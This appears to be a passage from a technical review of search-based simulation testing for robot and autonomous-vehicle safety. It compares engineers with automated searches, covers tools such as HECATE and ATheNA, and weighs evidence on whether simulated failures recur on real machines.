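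Seeded flaws would also be a good way to compare a search with people. Researchers could give the same cells to safety engineers who don't know what is wrong with them, and record which flaws the engineers and the search each find. The overlap matters as much as the totals. If engineers and a search each miss 20% of the flaws, and their misses are independent, using both leaves only 4% undetected. If they miss the same flaws, 20% remain undetected because the search finds nothing the engineers missed. The Karlsruhe experiments measured only how many flaws the searches missed.

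### What people and searches overlook

Without such an experiment, the best way to compare the two methods is to look at how they work. Huck argues that people are good at asking "what if" questions and computers at working through large numbers of states and combinations.

People can recognise hazards that the model leaves out. An engineer standing next to a robot may notice a sharp edge on the gripper or a cable on the floor. A search that checks only for collisions between the worker and the robot cannot report either. Engineers also know where problems are likely. As examples, Formica and colleagues mention faults reported in similar controllers and parts of a program that developers change often.

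Tests written by people are easier to understand and to trace back to a requirement than generated ones. A colleague can tell what a test is for from a name like "worker leans in beside the mat", and its expected result can refer to the relevant clause of a safety standard. A search returns a list of actions and numbers, such as eight small movements and a walking speed. An engineer can replay the run, but still has to work out which movements contributed to the hazard.

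A search is better than a person at finding dangerous combinations and timings. An engineer may think of a worker who forgets to wait, but is less likely to test that mistake together with two others at several walking speeds. Many of the hazards in the cell with the driverless vehicle involved such combinations. Timing is also hard to judge on paper, but the simulator calculates it in every run.

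### Combining written tests with a search

*Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) lists tests based on expert knowledge and tests from search algorithms as separate categories, but many tools combine them. In the simplest combination, engineers write the logical scenario and a search chooses the concrete values. *Search-based Testing in Automated Driving Control Applications* (2019) reports that this approach was used successfully in several industrial projects. For the mat cell, an engineer who already suspects the gap could specify the path around the mat and let the search vary only the speed and starting time.

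HECATE, a tool that Formica and colleagues describe, starts from a test case that an engineer has already written in Simulink. It works in four steps:

1. The engineer replaces some fixed values in the test sequence with parameters. For example, a test that sets a cruise control to 100 kilometres per hour could allow any speed from 60 to 130.
2. The tool turns the test assessment into a score that shows how close the system is to failing.
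3. A search tries different values and simulates each resulting test.
4. The tool returns a test that fails, or reports that it found none within the time limit.

The failing test keeps the structure of the original, so it should be fairly easy for the engineer to understand. The researchers tried HECATE on 18 models, including some from Toyota and Lockheed Martin, and used it while developing seven versions of a cruise control. A later version of HECATE, which can also derive the score from a table of requirements, found a failing test for 85% of its benchmarks. Formica and colleagues do not say how many of these failures the original tests would have found on their own, so it is hard to tell how much the search added.

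The method also depends on the quality of the original test. HECATE found far fewer failing tests for one of the automotive benchmarks than for the others, and Formica and colleagues attribute this to the engineers' knowledge and the particular system rather than to the tool. For example, if an engineer's test has the worker walk across the mat, varying the speed and starting time may never reveal the gap beside the mat.

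ATheNA, one of the tools in the yearly falsification competition, adds the engineer's knowledge to the score that guides its search. Suppose a car must not exceed 120 miles per hour. The tool derives one score from this requirement, and the engineer can add another that rewards pressing the accelerator, since this makes a violation more likely. On seven competition benchmarks, the combined score was better than the automatic one in most cases, though the result depended on how the two scores were weighted. If the engineer's assumption is wrong, the added score could presumably lead the search away from the failure.

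Engineers can also start the search from a set of good tests. Araiza-Illan and colleagues suggest this as a way to shorten the three hours of learning, but warn that the program may then concentrate on a few sets that already work well and explore less. Reserving part of the simulation budget for a search that starts without these tests could reduce that risk.

The practitioners Huck surveyed seem open to this kind of support. Most wanted simulation to help them analyse collisions, and some suggested partly automated hazard identification. But fewer than half expected simulation to replace collision measurements on real robots entirely, and most thought a group of people should carry out the risk assessment.

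Ease of use will probably matter as much as the choice of algorithm. Huck describes a graphical program, then still in development, in which users build a worker's movements from basic actions such as walking, sitting down and reaching. In *Development of a Simulation-based Risk Assessment Tool for HRC Applications* (Huck, Ledermann and colleagues, 2022), the Karlsruhe group and the robot manufacturer ABB combine recorded human movements with collision force estimates and search algorithms. They plan to turn this into a tool for ABB's simulator, RobotStudio, so engineers could run a search in the program they already use to design robot cells.

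## From a simulated failure to a hazard in the real system

A search produces a list of simulated accidents, and engineers must decide which ones could happen in the real cell. Huck and colleagues' program logs each unsafe state with the estimated collision force, the part of the body affected and the actions that led to it. An engineer replays the sequence, judges whether it is realistic, and decides whether the cell needs another protective measure. The group stresses that a person has to make this decision, because the model is simplified and they deliberately chose a cautious definition of an unsafe state.

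In the mat cell, the replay would show the worker walking past the left edge of the mat and reaching behind the fence. The engineer could widen the mat or extend the fence, then rerun the same sequence to check that the change prevents this accident. But a worker might still get around the longer fence by a slightly different path, so the engineer also needs to run a new search.

Tests generated for one program can miss hazards in a newer one. Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, used an evolutionary search to rearrange obstacles so that a four-legged inspection robot would come close to them. They generated 429 tests against one navigation program, ran them on a newer program, and then generated 422 tests against the newer one. In one of the five layouts, the newer program never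 triggered the robot's emergency stop in the old tests but did so in 8.3% of the new ones. It also reached its goal in 89.8% of the new tests, compared with 69.2% of the old ones, so the success rate alone would not have revealed the problem.

### Simulated accidents that are not hazards

Some findings result from how the program estimates force. In the six test cells of Huck and colleagues, the estimate used the robot's speed at the point of contact but ignored its direction, because the simple human figure did not allow a reliable calculation. An arm moving away from the worker at 1 metre per second therefore scored the same as one moving towards the worker at that speed. Huck and colleagues call this conservative, which is true for a retreating arm. But the estimate also seems to leave out the worker's speed. If a worker walks at 1.6 metres per second towards an arm approaching at 1 metre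 per second, they meet at 2.6 metres per second, so the estimate could be too low.

Other findings are failures of the task but not of safety. Khatiri's group counted a test as failed if the robot stopped to avoid a collision or ran out of time. The older navigation program succeeded in only 40.3% of its tests, but another 42.2% ended in a safety stop, so the protective function worked. An engineer looking for hazards would set most of these runs aside, although frequent stops may tempt workers to switch the protection off.

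It is harder to decide whether a person would really behave as the simulated one did. In *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked 30 licensed drivers to rate videos of dangerous traffic scenes that their program had generated. The scenes scored 4.77 out of 5 for plausibility and 4.93 for danger. All the videos came from the same method, so the ratings don't show how the drivers would have scored ordinary traffic or an absurd scene. Asking people who know the work is still a sensible check, and for a robot cell that would mean asking its operators.

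Implausible behaviour can also point to a plausible hazard. A simulated worker might zigzag for a second before leaning in beside the mat, but the zigzag may have nothing to do with the collision. The engineer can check by removing actions one at a time and rerunning the sequence. If a straight walk and a lean still lead to the collision, the hazard is realistic.

### Who is at fault in a provoked collision

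In the mobile robot study, Huck and colleagues excluded collisions in which the robot was stationary or the worker ran into a moving robot from behind, reasoning that these collisions do not reflect safety flaws on the robot's side.

The rule is reasonable, but it depends only on what happens at the moment of contact. Suppose the robot overtakes a worker, cuts in and brakes hard, and the worker walks into it. The robot is standing still by then, so the rule excludes the collision even though the robot's manoeuvre caused it. The rule can also count a collision against the robot when it had no time to react, for example if a worker steps sideways into it from 20 centimetres away as it slowly passes. It would be safer to label the excluded collisions and keep them in the log, so that an engineer can check a few.

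One way to test for avoidability is to replay the worker's actions and change only the robot's response. Suppose a worker steps out half a metre in front of a robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second, and the robot can slow down by 1 metre per second every second. Even if it brakes at once, it needs

1.5² / (2 × 1) = 1.125 metres

to stop, so no controller could prevent the collision by braking. At half the speed, the robot would need only 0.28 metres. The collision is unavoidable for the controller but not for the designer, who can set a lower speed limit near blind corners.

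Blame is a poor guide to which findings matter in a factory, because a collision that is entirely the worker's fault can still be a good reason to move a fence.

### Hazards that the model leaves out

A hazard cannot appear in the log if it depends on something missing from the model. Huck admits that choosing the simulated person's actions takes some intuition about which are relevant to safety, and that there are no general rules for choosing them. For robots in less orderly places than factories, such as delivery robots, Huck suggests first using STPA to identify the important actors and events. The search would then depend on the human analysis it is meant to supplement, but the analysts would only need to think of the actions, not the accidents they could cause.

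Simulations often leave out the sensors too. The real mobile robot's controller gets people's positions from ceiling cameras, but in the simulation it received the worker's exact position and heading at every step. A real camera may lose sight of somebody behind a shelf, or report their position late. If the worker is walking at 1.5 metres per second, a delay of 0.3 seconds makes the reported position wrong by 45 centimetres. Huck and colleagues leave such measurement errors to future work.

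Sensor errors can also change which design looks safest. Ghosh, Sowa and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, tested programs that correct a humanoid robot's movements when it gets too close to obstacles. One program pushes the robot away from obstacles as if by a repulsive force. With this program, the robot's collisions rose sharply when the researchers added small or medium random errors to the measured distances, but the robot had fewer collisions than with any other program when the measurements arrived late. The study covers one simulated task and its results are preliminary, so they are weak evidence for choosing a program. But they show that a search with perfect sensors may compare designs under the wrong conditions.

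A search that leaves out random component faults can also miss hazards, because a fault and a behaviour may be dangerous only in combination. If one corner of the mat stops responding, for example, the fault causes harm only when a worker steps there. Engineers could add a few faults to the search as extra parameters, though this would enlarge the search space.

### Failures replayed on real machines

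All the Karlsruhe experiments were simulated, so the evidence on whether simulated failures recur in real systems comes from experiments on other machines. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) built a detailed model of a test track in California. They simulated 1,294 variants of a scene in which a self-driving car turns right while a pedestrian hesitates in the road, and the car came too close to the pedestrian in about 2% of them. They then repeated two of the unsafe variants and five safe ones with a real car and a pedestrian dummy on a motor-driven platform.

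In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) tested a small rover that a neural network steers from camera images. Their search added patches of noise to the images to make the rover leave its track. They searched over disturbances rather than a person's behaviour, but they checked both simulated failures and simulated passes on the real rover. They simulated each of 60 disturbances twice and compared both results with what the real rover did.

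| Result in simulation | Real machine failed | Real machine stayed safe |
|---|---|---|
| Car: unsafe | 5 | 3 |
| Car: safe | 1 | 14 |
| Rover: failure | 58 | 3 |
| Rover: safe | 28 | 31 |

In both studies, a failure in simulation was a good reason to expect one in reality. The real car was unsafe in 5 of 8 runs of the variants that were unsafe in simulation, including one in which it hit the dummy, and in only 1 of 15 runs of the variants that were safe in simulation. If the simulation had no predictive value, a difference this large would occur less than 1% of the time. For the rover, 95% of the simulated failures recurred in reality, compared with a real failure rate of 72% (43 of 60) across all the disturbances.

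Passes in simulation were less reliable for the rover than for the car. The rover failed on the real track in almost half of the tests it had passed in simulation. Sohail and colleagues suggest sensor noise, friction and lighting as possible reasons, but the real track also had tighter turns than the simulated one, which kept the rover closer to the edge. Some of the missed failures may therefore be due to the difference in tracks rather than a flaw in the simulator. The car still had one close call, in a variant that had looked safe. In simulation it stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, measured from the centre of the car. On the track, the distance was about 6 metres in two runs and 1.94 metres in the third.

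Part of the discrepancy arose because an operator had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended, so its timing varied. Fremont and colleagues later reran four track tests in the simulator with the actual timings, but the paths still differed. The worst mismatch in position or timing was 5 to 11 metres or seconds between simulated and real runs, compared with only 1 to 4 among the simulated runs. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator misjudged the effect of a slight slope.

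A failure that recurs may not have the same cause each time. In one run of an unsafe variant, the car failed to detect the pedestrian dummy for at least a second and hit it. In another run of the same variant, the car kept switching between giving way and going ahead. Fixing the detection problem would not have prevented the second failure, so engineers should replay a dangerous sequence several times before deciding what to repair.

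Physical tests are too slow to replace the search. About eight people took half a day to set up the track, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes. Running all 1,294 variants at that rate would take 27 to 40 eight-hour days. A search is therefore useful for choosing what to test on the real machine, even if its results are sometimes wrong.

Drone tests gave a similar result to the car tests. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) reports that field tests reproduced four of six faults found in simulation. The other two came from differences between the simulated and real behaviour of the geofence, which keeps a drone inside a permitted area, and of the failsafe. According to the paper, these mismatches are also useful because they show where the simulator needs improvement.

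The real-world tests by Liu's group are weaker evidence on this point. The group recreated two generated scenes on a closed road and ran each one 15 times. The car reacted too late to a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstacle in 11 of the 15 runs, and failed to avoid an accelerating scooter in 9 of 15. These results show that the scenes are difficult for a real car, but the group doesn't report simulated runs of the same car, so we can't tell how well the simulator predicts its failures.

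Researchers who check simulated failures on the real system seldom check simulated passes too. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), which covers AI agents that write programs for robots, there are few measurements of whether a program that passes in simulation also works on the robot. The paper describes one system that uses a few physical trials to correct its simulator, then screens repairs in the corrected simulator. That system learned tasks such as folding towels with about ten minutes of real robot time. Engineers could do something similar for a robot cell by first measuring stopping distances and sensor delays, since small errors in these values can turn a safe run into a collision.

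*Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of software testing for robots, includes wear, friction and imperfect sensor calibration among the things simulators represent poorly. Wear is especially a problem for a design-time analysis because it changes the cell after the analysis is finished. A robot with worn brakes may need a longer distance to stop than the one in the model.

### Industrial use and the status of the results

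The clearest account of regular industrial use comes from ANYbotics, the Swiss company that makes the four-legged robot. Adapting the search took one developer three months at about 80% of full time. Over the next six months, the company used it on five versions of its navigation software before testing on real robots. All eight engineers who then answered a survey rated the search effective at finding unknown failures. One said they would not release a new navigation program without it.

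Half of the engineers had marginal concerns about the difference between simulation and reality, and half had none. One wrote that they had never seen a failure that the search had not already found. But Khatiri and colleagues also report that field tests of the released software revealed two new types of failure, so the comment cannot be true of the whole project. The team then generated simulated tests for these failures. The search also varied only the positions of fixed obstacles, and the engineers asked for moving ones, so these results are not yet evidence about people walking around a robot.

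The tool that the Karlsruhe group developed with ABB is closer to the problem of worker safety, but it was at an earlier stage. Huck and colleagues had only preliminary results in 2022, and two years later Huck wrote that the techniques in the thesis were not ready for real-world use. The improvements Huck considered necessary included more detailed human models and less modeling work. Limited computing power was probably not the main obstacle, since the experiments had run on ordinary consumer computers.

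Search results can already contribute to the risk assessment that safety standards require. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-2, which Huck cites, requires an ISO 12100 risk assessment for every robot system. A replayed accident can go straight into the hazard identification step, but a search that finds nothing doesn't complete that step.

Aviation certifiers have given weight to simulation evidence, as in the approval of ACAS X. At ANYbotics, six of the eight engineers saw at least some potential for using the generated reports as formal evidence that the software meets its requirements. This was their opinion about future use and does not show that a regulator has accepted such a report.

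### An addition to expert analysis

Huck wants the search to supplement expert analysis, because each method misses hazards that another might find. Huck also anticipates the objection that today's robot cells are simple enough for people to analyse without such complicated tools. Huck replies that robots will become more autonomous and their applications more complex, which may well be right.

Engineers have more reason to rely on simulation when the controller is a neural network, because they can run it as a black box but can hardly inspect it. But learned controllers also make simulation less trustworthy, because they often depend on camera images, which simulators reproduce imperfectly, and some respond differently to the same situation. The lack of alternatives is a good reason to run the search, but it doesn't make a safe result more reliable.

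Designers can often avoid depending on the learned part alone. For example, they could pair a neural network with a backup laser scanner like the mobile robot's. The scanner's task is simple enough for an expert to analyse with established methods, and the search can then test the scanner and the controller together. An expert could also have found the gap between the mobile robot's scanner areas from the floor plan, and could certainly fix it after seeing it in the replay.
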